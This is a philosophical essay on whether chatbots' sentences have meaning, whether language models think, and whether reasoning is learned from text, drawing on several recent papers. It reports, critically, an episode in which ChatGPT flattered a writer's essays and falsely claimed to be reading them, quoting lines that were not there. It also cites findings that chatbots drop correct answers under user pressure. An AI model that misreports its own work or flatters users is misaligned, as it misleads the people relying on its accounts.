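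This last reason is true only of the input, because the network's layers then adjust the list to the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe this for the word "racket". During training, it sometimes appears near "tennis" and "serve", and sometimes near "din" and "banging". To predict these neighbours, the network has to compute different numbers for the two kinds of occurrence. Stone and Stojnić cite studies that found models do separate word senses this way.

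Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. But the activations that produce the word very probably resemble those for other sentences about animals, not those for sentences about cricket. If Sita's implicit intention consists in one of her two concepts causing her words, the model has something rather similar.

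They could answer that two different lists of numbers are still only numbers, which could stand for anything. That is a fair objection, but it is about what connects any of the model's activations with bats, and no longer has much to do with ambiguity.

### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić present the whole dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

- A chatbot's sentences are meaningful.
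- A sentence is meaningful only if whoever or whatever produces it has an intention to communicate.
- Chatbots have no intentions to communicate.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbots' sentences are meaningful. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold that chatbots do have the relevant mental states. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires an intention to communicate, whether the speaker is a chatbot or a person.

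Their evidence comes from speakers who say something they didn't intend. Someone in a trivia contest means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The answer loses a point because it is false. The sentence still has a meaning, and "rats" in it still means rats. In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse has misunderstood the doctor but has not misread the message.

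According to the psychology that Stone and Stojnić rely on, a speaker who wants to mention a dog activates the word "dog" in a mental store of words and, more weakly, related words such as "cat" and "bone". The speaker's system selects the most active word, which is sometimes the wrong one. They hold that which word a speaker utters depends on which item the system selected, and that the item's identity depends on its history. "Racket" for the sporting equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. On this view, waves that happen to wash the shape of "Spain" into a beach haven't produced the word, because they didn't select it. A language model does select among words, which it acquired from people's writing. Stone and Stojnić compare it to a chess program, whose outputs count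 as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

This account fits the common judgement about Sita. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said is false. Her case therefore doesn't show that intentions to communicate are needed.

Pronouns are harder to explain without intentions. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of the language settle what a pronoun refers to, and they use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence odd because they hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though the speaker obviously means Thatcher. If the speaker's intention settled the reference, the sentence should sound fine. This is good evidence of a rule for sentences with this kind of parallel structure, but it doesn't show that rules always produce a single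 answer. When a chatbot writes the other example without any context, perhaps nothing settles which of the two women was wearing red glasses. But a sentence with a few possible readings still has meaning. If this one is true, a reader learns from it that someone saw Maya.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need to assume that chatbots' sentences have meanings. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them extravagantly. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and it quoted lines that were not in her essay. According to Stone and Stojnić, it had not retrieved the essays. The natural complaint is that the reply was false, but it could be false only if it had a meaning.

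Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the reply has an *ersatz meaning*. On their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and interpret it that way. This often works, as with the answer about flying mammals, because the interpretation that makes the answer relevant is also the one most likely to teach the reader something. The proposal explains how people learn from chatbots. But if a missing intention is enough to make meaning a pretence, the nurse was pretending too, which is hard to believe.

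They do allow that a machine can pass on meaning. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson meant, since the copier preserves her text. To show that language models don't pass on meaning this way, they imagine a community that writes exactly the same strings as English speakers but means different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights and write the same answers, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same copies in both communities, and they accept that its copies are meaningful. The important difference is that the copier repeats Carson's sentences, whereas the model composes new ones. So they need to show that only a mind can apply the conventions of English to a new sentence, and the imaginary community doesn't help with that.

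### Using a language that others made

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, concedes more to the sceptics than Stone and Stojnić need to. He doubts that models' internal states are about anything in the way beliefs are. If engineers trained a network on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing, it would presumably learn to predict that language just as well. So learning to predict text doesn't seem to give a network the function of tracking the world. Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers, including whether the answers are true, but Grindrod considers this too marginal to give a model's internal states content. That was more convincing in 2024, before companies put much more effort into training models on problems with checkable answers.

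But he thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong test. A theory of how mental states get their content need not also explain what it takes to use a word meaningfully, because someone who uses a word can rely on a language that already exists. He illustrates this with two theories.

One is Evans's account of names, which divides the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal with the bearer of the name directly and add to what the community knows about it. Consumers pick up the name and the associated information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can all still refer to him. Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. This seems about right, since it gives models a place in the language but makes them dependent on people who have met the things the models write about. Evans also required a speaker to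 intend to take part in the practice of using the name. Grindrod drops this requirement, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object to that.

In the other theory, Ruth Millikan treats words somewhat as biologists treat organs. A heart is for pumping blood, even if it fails to, because pumping is why hearts have survived. Similarly, speakers and hearers keep reproducing a form of words because it does something useful for both. Statements, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. On this theory, a sentence gets its meaning from the history of its forms, regardless of what is in the speaker's mind. That history plays no part in explaining an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence, but it helps explain a model's output, because training adjusts the model to the patterns that the history has left in text.

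Grindrod denies that the same is true of a very simple program that picks the word that most often follows the last one. But that program's choices also depend on how people have used words, so the difference seems to be one of degree. It is not clear how much of a word's history a system must pick up before its output means something.

### Grice and Dummett again

This is the old dispute over whether thought or language comes first, now applied to chatbots. Like Grice, Hattiangadi and Schoubye put thought first, and they hold that it comes first each time someone uses a sentence. Grindrod replies with a distinction from the philosopher Emma Borg. Perhaps people needed intentions to establish the conventions of English, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs such an intention each time they use an existing convention. In that case, thought came before language in the history of the species,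 but a chatbot can still write a meaningful sentence without having a thought.

Accepting this doesn't commit anyone to Dummett's view. Grindrod, like Stone and Stojnić, explains what a chatbot's sentence means without mentioning the chatbot's thoughts, but none of them goes on to explain thoughts through sentences. A follower of Dummett might take that further step and conclude that a good enough chatbot understands what it writes. Stone and Stojnić explicitly leave this open. When Anthropic's chatbot Claude writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but whether Claude means this is a separate question.

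So they justify taking the sentence at face value, but give no reason to think that anything had the thought it expresses. In Guinzburg's exchange, for example, she knew exactly what "I am actually reading them" meant, but it would have been a mistake to infer that something believed it, or even that something was lying to her.

### Does the system think so?

According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein concluded in 2024 that language models plausibly have mental representations on several leading theories. Some of these theories require that a state carry information about the thing it represents, others that it have a function connected with that thing, and others that the relations between states mirror relations in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein were less sure that such representations amount to beliefs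 and desires. Most theories of belief require more than representation. A thermometer's mercury level carries information about the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't believe that it is cold, in part because it doesn't do anything about the cold. A person who believes that it is cold and wants to be warm puts on a coat. It is much less clear what a chatbot wants, or whether choosing the next token is an action in the relevant sense.

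Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and knowledge. They start with what people observe when they use it. When someone asks for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers. They reason that if it answers questions, it must also have much of what answering involves, such as beliefs about the subject and the aim of replying correctly.

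Cappelen and Dever also attack two common ways of dismissing the idea. One is to say that a language model is *just* autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is woven fibres of cotton and linen, and Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but neither is only that. To justify the "just", a sceptic would have to show that predicting text explains everything the system does and that nothing explained in this way could be understanding. The other is to treat blunders as proof that the model has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and adults remember things that never happened, though both have minds. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

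These replies work well against slogans, but the positive case depends on the observations. Guinzburg could at first have observed, in the same sense, that ChatGPT was reading her essays. Cappelen and Dever can rightly say that minds also make things up, but the example shows that a user's natural description of what a chatbot is doing can be wrong. Stone and Stojnić object that if ChatGPT has communicative intentions, Cappelen and Dever need to explain what those intentions are, since we know a good deal about how it works and find nothing that obviously fits.

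Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue for the opposite conclusion, that ChatGPT doesn't think. Their premises are that if it thinks, it is rational, and that if it thinks, it is not rational. As Gottlieb and colleagues explain the argument, a rational thinker in most cases infers correctly, so that the beliefs it starts from support the belief it arrives at. Stoljar and Zhang hold that the beliefs a chatbot started from would all be about patterns of tokens, so any conclusions it reached about the world would not follow from them. For example, it would infer from "the word 'Madrid' often comes after 'the capital of Spain is'" that "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

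That step is not obviously bad. If people mostly write the truth about capitals, then what they usually write is good evidence of which city is the capital. A prisoner who learned geography only from library books could reason in much the same way. Stoljar and Zhang would have to show that a model lacks whatever makes this reasonable for the prisoner, such as the belief that the books are about real places.

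Gottlieb and colleagues attack the other premise, that anything that thinks is rational. Stoljar and Zhang had said that if a supposed thinker never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to conclude that it wasn't a thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference, and making inferences is thinking. A mathematics teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's proof doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. They also describe a lioness that has learned to attack giraffes when deep sand traps their legs. When she attacks in sand that is slightly too shallow and gets kicked in the head, she has still made a judgment, though a bad one. The argument refutes the idea that irrationality excludes thinking, but Stoljar and Zhang could still make the weaker claim that we would have no evidence of inference in a system that never got one right.

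After rejecting the argument, Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. A good reason can change an inference but not an association. For example, someone who has been sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it for years. Telling her that the sickness came from poison someone had added, not from the fish itself, won't help. The feeling fades only if she keeps smelling lutefisk without getting sick (extinction) or starts smelling it alongside something pleasant (counterconditioning).

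Gottlieb and colleagues then compare this with how engineers change what a model does. A toy model trained only on Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If engineers train it further on Wikipedia, where that pair hardly ever occurs, it will gradually stop. They call this extinction. They use the term counterconditioning for cases where a model stops giving a reply, such as "That's a stupid question", because raters keep scoring it low. Engineers can also make a model's choice of tokens more or less random, but that doesn't target any particular step in its thinking.

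The comparison describes training well, but we can't tell from how a system learned whether it now makes inferences. Children also learn a lot through repetition and praise, including long division. The more important test is what happens after training, when a user gives the model a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues call this the trickiest case and deny that it is rational persuasion. Yet a chatbot told that the lutefisk was poisoned will normally stop blaming the fish, whereas the nausea in their example doesn't change with such information. Some evidence does support their view. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, which looks like yielding to pressure. To find out whether a model is responding to reasons or to pressure, one would have to compare how much its answer changes when a user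 insists equally firmly on a good objection and a bad one.

### Contents with no human sentence

All these arguments assume that any thoughts a chatbot has are ones people could have too, such as the thought that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a model might instead have contents that humans can't grasp. They call their chapter on this speculative, but they think that we should take the possibility seriously and that tests designed for human minds would be a poor way to look for such contents.

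Suppose a network that forecasts the weather sorts days into two groups, using a pattern in thousands of measurements that nobody can describe more briefly than by listing them all. We could call the days in one group "grue days" and write "Today is a grue day". A sentence can therefore express this thought, and the expressibility version of Parallelism survives. But people could use the sentence only by asking the network what to call each day. In Evans's sense, they would be consumers of the word and the network would be its only producer. They could pass the thought on but couldn't tell for themselves whether it was true.

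Davidson argued in 1974 that if we can't translate any of what a creature supposedly says, we have no grounds for regarding it as speech. This is a reason to doubt that we could ever discover contents entirely beyond us. His argument is weaker against a system that shares most of our contents and has a few strange ones, because we could use the familiar ones to interpret the rest. But if Stone and Stojnić are right, a chatbot's English words have their ordinary English meanings, so we shouldn't expect to find the strange contents in what it ordinarily writes, even if the model represents them.

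### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a conversation without thinking. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length, say an hour of typing. Each time the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. During the test it would respond as sensibly as a person, because people wrote all of its lines, but Block thought the machine itself had no more intelligence than a toaster.

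Anyone who typed to Block's machine would observe what Cappelen and Dever observe when they use ChatGPT. They could ask for the capital of France, get the right answer, and go on to discuss French cooking. If Block is right that the machine understands nothing, then no transcript, however impressive, can *prove* that the system that produced it understands anything, because a lookup table could have produced the same transcript.

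The table machine's sentences raise fewer doubts about meaning than a language model's do, because the programmers wrote them and intended them as replies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore accept them as meaningful, as they do photocopies. The text would also be good evidence of the programmers' thoughts, though not of any thought in the machine.

Nobody could build the machine. Suppose the user sends a single message of 100 tokens, which is roughly 75 English words, and that there are 50,000 tokens to choose from at each place. The number of possible messages is

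50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

By common estimates, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store the reply to one message, the table would need 10³⁹⁰ universes. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, which Block's programmers would leave out. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ messages would remain, or 10²⁰ for every atom. This table would also cover only one short message, whereas people often have long conversations with chatbots.

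A real model is tiny by comparison. Gottlieb and colleagues mention a rumour that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has 1.7 trillion weights. Even if each weight could hold a complete reply, the model could store answers to only about 10¹² of those 10¹⁰⁰ messages. Models do memorise some passages from their training text, but almost every message longer than a few words is new, so the model has to compute its reply. Similarly, a pocket calculator can multiply any of the roughly 10²⁰ pairs of numbers of up to ten digits without storing a table of the answers.

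This makes text from a real system better evidence than Block's example suggests. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that no physical machine could store such a table, so we can rule it out when judging how a machine passed a conversational test. A model that replies sensibly to millions of new messages must be using regularities in language, the world, or both.

But some regularities can be used without understanding. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s as a caricature of a psychotherapist, had no table of conversations either. It used a small set of patterns to turn the user's words into questions, and Weizenbaum reported that people felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. A language model uses far more regularities than ELIZA did, including many that depend on what words mean. In an ordinary conversation, it is hard to tell whether the model has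 worked out an answer or found a simpler pattern that usually gives the same one, because both produce the same text.

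## A toilet roll on a sloping table: reasoning learned from text

On 7 August 2024 the philosopher Daniel Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened toilet roll on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the other three. It answered that the table would tilt towards the short leg and the roll would start rolling that way, at a speed that depended on the angle and friction, until something stopped it or it fell off the edge. Rothschild reports the exchange in *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs*. He made up the question himself, and this was his first attempt. He thinks the answer is cogent, though not sophisticated.

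Someone with a real table might disagree with ChatGPT's answer. A square table with one short leg can stand level on the other three, and it tips towards the short leg when something sits on that side. If the legs are 30 inches apart, the slope is then about 1 in 21, or less than three degrees. A roll lying on its side might well roll down that slope, but one standing on its end would stay put. Still, the question calls the table uneven, and most people would probably have answered as ChatGPT did. But a system could also reach that answer just by using the pattern that round things roll down slopes.

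People have drawn at least three conclusions from answers like this. One is that training on language gives a model its ability to reason. Another is that reasoning consists in using language. The third is the teacher's inference about the pupil and the moon, that good text proves there was reasoning behind it. Any one of these could be true without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

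### Half a minute of video

Rothschild argues for the first. His premise is that the last decade's work in AI has shown that only systems with extensive training in natural language are good at *domain-general reasoning*. A domain is a subject such as number, location, the behaviour of objects or the aims of other agents, and a system reasons domain-generally if it can draw on many of these and combine them in a single inference. His standard for reasoning is fairly low. The system must regularly reach reasonable conclusions without just repeating what it has memorised, but it needn't have beliefs or intentions.

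When ChatGPT gives a relevant answer about toilet rolls, it is doing more than producing English. Rothschild makes this point in reply to the objection that a language model works in only one domain, language. The reply imagines a fluent idiot who is asked why different American states have different birds as mascots and says, "Birds build nests in many states." The sentence is good English and roughly on the topic, but it doesn't answer the question. A system could master English and still talk like this all day.

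Other kinds of AI have been very successful at narrower tasks, such as recognising faces and beating the best human players at Go. But a network that learns to play a video game typically needs far more practice than a person does, and what it learns is mostly about that game. Rothschild says his claim would be false if a system without language training could learn new games about as quickly as people can, or could continue videos in ways that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and what people are likely to do.

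He explains this by saying that language compresses information. Thirty seconds of video at the quality of a very poor video call takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. If someone steals your bicycle from outside your office, the message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while fifteen seconds of poor video of the theft takes about 12 million, or 60,000 times as much. The video also shows the thief's jacket and the tool that cut the lock, but you don't need either to work out how you will get home.

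Chess notation is even more compact than language, but it can describe only chess. Video can show almost anything that happens, but at enormous length. Language is both compact and general, and Rothschild thinks this combination makes general reasoning *computationally tractable*, meaning that a machine can do it with a realistic amount of data and computing power. A system that learns from video has to discover which features of a scene matter before it can infer anything from them, whereas text already contains many of those abstractions because the writers have picked out the bicycle, the theft and the owner.

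File size is only a rough guide to how hard something is to predict. As Rothschild acknowledges in a footnote, the difficulty depends on how probability is spread over the possibilities, not on how many there are. A model with 50,000 tokens to choose from has 50,000 possible next steps, while a tiny grey picture of 100 by 100 dots, with 256 shades for each dot, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. But nearly all of those versions are meaningless speckle, and the next frame of a video usually looks very like the last one. A better reason to think that video is hard is that much of what remains unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, has nothing to do with what anyone wants to know.

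Another possible explanation is that models learn to reason from text because people fill it with reasoning, in proofs, repair manuals, court judgments and answers to questions about wobbly tables. This content may matter more than the compactness of text. A century of railway timetables would be compact too, but nobody expects a network trained on those to reason well about tables. Rothschild comes close to saying this when he notes that models benefit from exposure to a great deal of information in linguistic form, and that this can't be separated from their learning the language. On both explanations, training on text is a cause of the ability to reason, but they predict different results from training on a compact code that contains no arguments.

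### Networks that watch

Rothschild drafted the paper in 2024. In a note to the May 2026 version, he says he would discuss newer systems, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, if he were writing now, but he doesn't think they would significantly change his basic argument. One sentence in the paper does need changing. It says that no neural networks learn intuitive physics, causal reasoning and how agents behave just by training on video, and the part about physics was already doubtful by early 2025.

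V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned from video without any text. During training, engineers hid parts of each clip, and the network predicted a list of numbers that summarised the missing pixels. It learned how to make these summaries during the same training. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta gave it a test much like Wynn's experiment with infants. They showed it pairs of videos, one of which was physically impossible, for example because an object disappeared behind a screen. The network passed if its prediction error was greater for the impossible one. It was right on 98 per cent of the pairs in one collection, where guessing would give 50, but only on 66 and 62 per cent in two others. Networks that predicted the pixels directly did much worse, and so did language models that could take video as input.

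V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on about 62 more hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data. Given a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place, it predicted the results of various movements and chose the most promising. Meta reported that the model successfully picked up and moved unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 per cent of the time. This is a simple kind of planning that uses no words. But Meta also published a harder set of videos of impossible events that month, on which people were nearly perfect and most of the models tested did little better than chance.

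In September 2025 Google researchers reported that the company's video generator Veo 3 could solve mazes by generating a video of something moving along the right path. On small mazes it succeeded at least once in ten attempts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the previous version. These results can't refute Rothschild's claim, though they may look like a stronger counterexample, because the claim is only about systems without language training. Veo 3 learned from videos with captions, and a language model rewrites the user's request before it reaches the generator.

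Networks can learn some physics from video alone, but a weaker premise still holds, that none of these systems reasons about anything like the range of subjects ChatGPT does. V-JEPA did better than the networks that predicted every pixel because it worked with summaries that left out irrelevant detail. So Rothschild seems right that abstraction makes prediction easier, but his explanation needs amending, because a network can sometimes make the abstractions itself.

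### Grammar first, arithmetic later

Mahowald and colleagues give a different account of what models learn from text. They distinguish *formal linguistic competence*, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional linguistic competence*, the ability to use the language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" needs "are", although the nearest noun is singular. It also covers oddities like "a beautiful five days in Austin", where English allows "a" before a plural. Functional competence draws on abilities that aren't specific to language, of which they discuss four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and understanding other people. They base the division on the evidence from aphasia and brain imaging.

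They also name two fallacies. The first, "good at language → good at thought", is the inference that whatever wrote a long, coherent text must know a lot and reason well. The second, "bad at thought → bad at language", is the inference that a model that makes silly mistakes about the world can't be a good model of language. Each statement is the contrapositive of the other, so if one is false, both are. But enthusiasts tend to commit the first fallacy and critics the second.

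In early 2024, when Mahowald and colleagues were writing, models had mastered the form of English but were inconsistent at everything else. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three digits. GPT-4 did well with small numbers but badly with large ones. Models sometimes wrote things like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They seemed to pass tests of whether they understood that a character can be wrong about where an object is, but they failed when researchers added a sentence saying that someone had told the character where it really was. Some models could recognise "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English, but when told that the syntax was better, they had trouble inferring that the semantics was too.

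These reports are now out of date, but models' later success at three-digit sums didn't refute the distinction. If anything, the order of events supports it. Mahowald and colleagues date grammatical fluency to about GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Asked to complete "The meaning of life is", GPT-2 wrote in good English that "people are just machines", along with a sentence about being with people that made little sense. Reliable arithmetic came years later, though GPT-2 should already have been able to do sums if formal competence brought reasoning with it.

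Learning to reason also took more than predicting text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model further by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model wrote out its working before each answer. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The rewards mattered a great deal, but DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, and rewards for right answers are of little use if a model never gets one right.

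Results since then have been remarkable but uneven. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME in December 2025, but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders (about nine years old). A year earlier, OpenAI's o1 had matched the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students on the AIME, but couldn't play noughts and crosses properly.

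An AIME paper has only 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, so a perfect score shows that the model found the answers but not that its working was sound. Companies also train their models heavily on problems of this type. Contests for nine-year-olds tend to rely on pictures, so GPT-5.2 may have lost some of its marks by misreading a drawing rather than by reasoning badly. Models have also improved quickly since December 2025, so this gap may already have closed. The comparison still shows that we can't assume, as we could with a human contestant, that a model which does well on a hard test will do well on one that people find easier.

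Mahowald and colleagues left open the possibility that language models could acquire functional competence. They pointed out that people put much of what they know about the world into words, so in principle a model could learn much of it from text alone. But they suspected that a model would need separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, which engineers might build in or training might produce.

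### What there is to learn in a text

Lupyan et al. think this still gives language too small a role. They agree that a model probably uses different circuits to make verbs agree with nouns and to suggest a diagnosis. But the model learned to make diagnoses by reading, so they don't think having separate circuits makes that ability independent of language, just as they don't think it does for abilities in the adult brain.

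Lupyan et al. say that words are abstractions other people have already discovered. Hardly anyone could invent a system of number words, but children pick one up while learning to talk. A large vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions, and the sentences people write show how they fit together. Knowing what heat does to an egg helps to predict the next word of a recipe. So a powerful enough network that has to predict recipes, novels and scientific papers will end up with what Lupyan et al. call a compressed model of the world, or at least of the world as people see it. They cite evidence that models have learned about relations between colours and sounds, and about causes, which many philosophers and psychologists had thought nobody could learn by passive observation, let alone by reading.

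They also say that evidence against their view would have to come from comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using tests that don't need words. They predict that networks trained without language could acquire the sort of intelligence other animals have, but would struggle with analogies, sophisticated understanding of other minds, and skills that have nothing to do with survival. V-JEPA 2 more or less fits this prediction, since a robot arm that can move a cup is doing something many animals can do. But it isn't the comparison they ask for, because Meta's researchers weren't trying to teach it analogies, and its size, data and training don't match those of any language model.

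In November 2025 the writer Benjamin Riley took the opposite view in an essay for The Verge, a technology news site. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Can't Think*, he argued that "human thinking is largely independent of human language", and that we therefore have little reason to expect better models of language to match or surpass human intelligence. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* presented this as bad news for the whole industry. The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* reports that a judge in Michigan cited the essay when imposing sanctions for a court filing prepared with ChatGPT. The filing referred to real cases but got their facts wrong, which anyone can check by reading the cases, without taking a position on the neuroscience.

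Riley relied on Fedorenko and colleagues' findings and reported them correctly, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them. S.A. can subtract without using grammar, but this doesn't show what a network can or can't learn from billions of pages written by people like him.

An anonymous reply, *The Larger Language Mistake*, makes a similar point. Fedorenko and colleagues say that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects. So a system might recover a good deal of that structure from language, even if language and reasoning occupy separate areas of the brain. This seems right, though it doesn't tell us how much a system could recover. The reply is less convincing about skills like riding a bicycle, Riley's example of knowledge that people can't put into words. It answers that a detailed enough description would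 let a reader infer what riding involves. Perhaps it would, but someone who had only read the description still wouldn't be able to ride.

Riley also wrote that a person can still think without language, but that if you take language away from a language model, nothing is left. The reply compares this to taking neural activity away from a brain. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a language model without text still has its weights. But Riley's observation is about what the model is made from, so it doesn't settle what the model can do.

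The evidence supports a moderate form of the claim about causes. Systems that now reason across many subjects can do so in large part because they were trained on text. DeepSeek's results show that this isn't the whole reason, and nobody has yet tested whether some other kind of data would have worked as well.

### Falling blocks

The claim that reasoning *consists* in using language is much less plausible, and Rothschild doesn't make it. He says that his view, on which language makes some inferences easier, is compatible with that of Fedorenko and colleagues. The people with aphasia are evidence against the stronger claim, and Tenenbaum describes in detail what wordless reasoning might be like.

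He holds that thinking comes before language, both in evolution and in each child. A mouse has no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours, yet it can find its way around, predict what objects will do and act on its goals. On his account, minds begin with an ability to build models of the world and use them to make good bets. Language later extends this ability enormously by letting people learn from the dead and imagine situations that nobody has ever been in.

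One of his examples is that people can look at a picture of a tower of blocks and say whether it looks likely to fall. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick built a computer model of how people might do this. The model reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and runs it forward for a few moments in a rough physics simulator, like the one in a video game. Its judgments closely matched people's, though nobody had trained it on towers. It could also predict whether more red blocks or more yellow ones would fall if someone bumped the table. In January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reported that language models that also accept pictures had trouble matching people's judgments about such towers, even when they could name the colours of the blocks correctly. Those models are old by now, but the simulator shows that a system can reach this kind of answer without using words.

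Tenenbaum and three colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions. If someone tells you that a table has tall stacks of red blocks in the middle and a few short stacks at the edge, you can guess what a bump would do. A language model translated each description into a short program, and the simulator ran the program to work out the answer. The results predicted people's answers almost as well as the results from pictures had.

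The two jobs are harder to separate in the team's more ambitious system, which makes judgments about team sports. You learn, for instance, that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and have to say how strong Sam is. Then you learn that Kay barely slept the night before. A language model suggests what might be relevant, such as that tired people paddle less hard, and writes a small program that includes it. A separate procedure then calculates the probabilities. The results were closer to people's judgments than those of a language model that reasoned in words alone. Tenenbaum takes this as support for putting rational thought first and language second. But the idea that tired people paddle less hard came from the language model, which had learned it from text. Deciding which facts bear on a problem is a large part of reasoning, and here the language model makes most of those decisions.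 These studies also measure how closely the results match people's judgments, which aren't always right.

One could defend a weaker claim, that *language models* reason by using language, even if people and simulators don't have to. Language models do better on many problems if they write out the steps first, and Rothschild takes the success of models that do this as further support for his view. Writing out the steps does help them, but comparing final scores can't show whether the reasoning takes place in those steps.

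### "To fish, you are a giant"

A model that has learned from people's writing need not have learned to do what people do. In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that language models haven't, and that they model a collection of texts rather than the human capacity that produced them. He archived the paper as a draft he isn't entirely happy with, but he stands by its general argument, which is about the form in which a network holds information while it works.

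To understand a sentence, people seem to need more structure than a list, which only puts items in order. A tree, for example, can group "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit with "keys" at its head. Klein doubts that the network in a language model can build trees, because each token's list of numbers depends only on that token and earlier ones. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant" it is a noun, but a reader finds out which only from the later words. A person can then go back and reinterpret "fish", but the network's numbers for "fish" are the same in both sentences because later words can't change them.

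This is a difference between the network and a human reader, but it may matter less than Klein thinks. When the network reaches "giant", it can use everything before that word to work out the right reading there, without changing anything at "fish". Klein admits that later positions could in principle carry the structure of the whole sentence up to that point, but he sees no mechanism for it. However, Mahowald and colleagues cite studies that found information about tree-like structure in models' activations, and others that altered the activations to see the effect. Klein also limits his argument to very simple models, with examples from OpenAI's first GPT.

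He doesn't mean to belittle language models. He suggests that language is partly a technology, a "discourse machine" that lets anyone who has mastered it turn some sentences into further sentences that fit the context. People and networks learned to operate it in different ways. Similarly, a schoolchild multiplies with a table of products and carrying, while an old-fashioned engineer slides one ruler along another. Both get 56 for seven times eight, but they make different mistakes. The child may forget to carry, and the engineer may misread the third digit.

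If two methods can give the same answer, a single good answer is weak evidence of which one was used. So good text does not prove reasoning, except in Rothschild's thin sense, in which a system reasons if it reliably reaches good conclusions. Even in that sense, the toilet roll example isn't enough on its own. Rothschild doesn't present it as experimental evidence, and Mahowald and colleagues warn against relying on single examples. They describe models that seemed to recognize when one sentence follows from another, but were mostly checking whether the sentences had words in common. When researchers removed that clue, performance could fall to the level of guessing.

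A better test is to vary the question in ways that matter to one method and not to the other. We could stand the toilet roll on its end, swap it for a box of tissues, or put it on the side of the table away from the short leg. Someone imagining the table will change their answer each time, but a system that has only learned that round things roll down slopes will still predict that the upright roll goes off the edge. If a model correctly answers a long series of such questions that are new to it, it must be using something that behaves a lot like knowledge of tables. Its method could still be unlike any person's, and it may then fail on questions that no person would get wrong.

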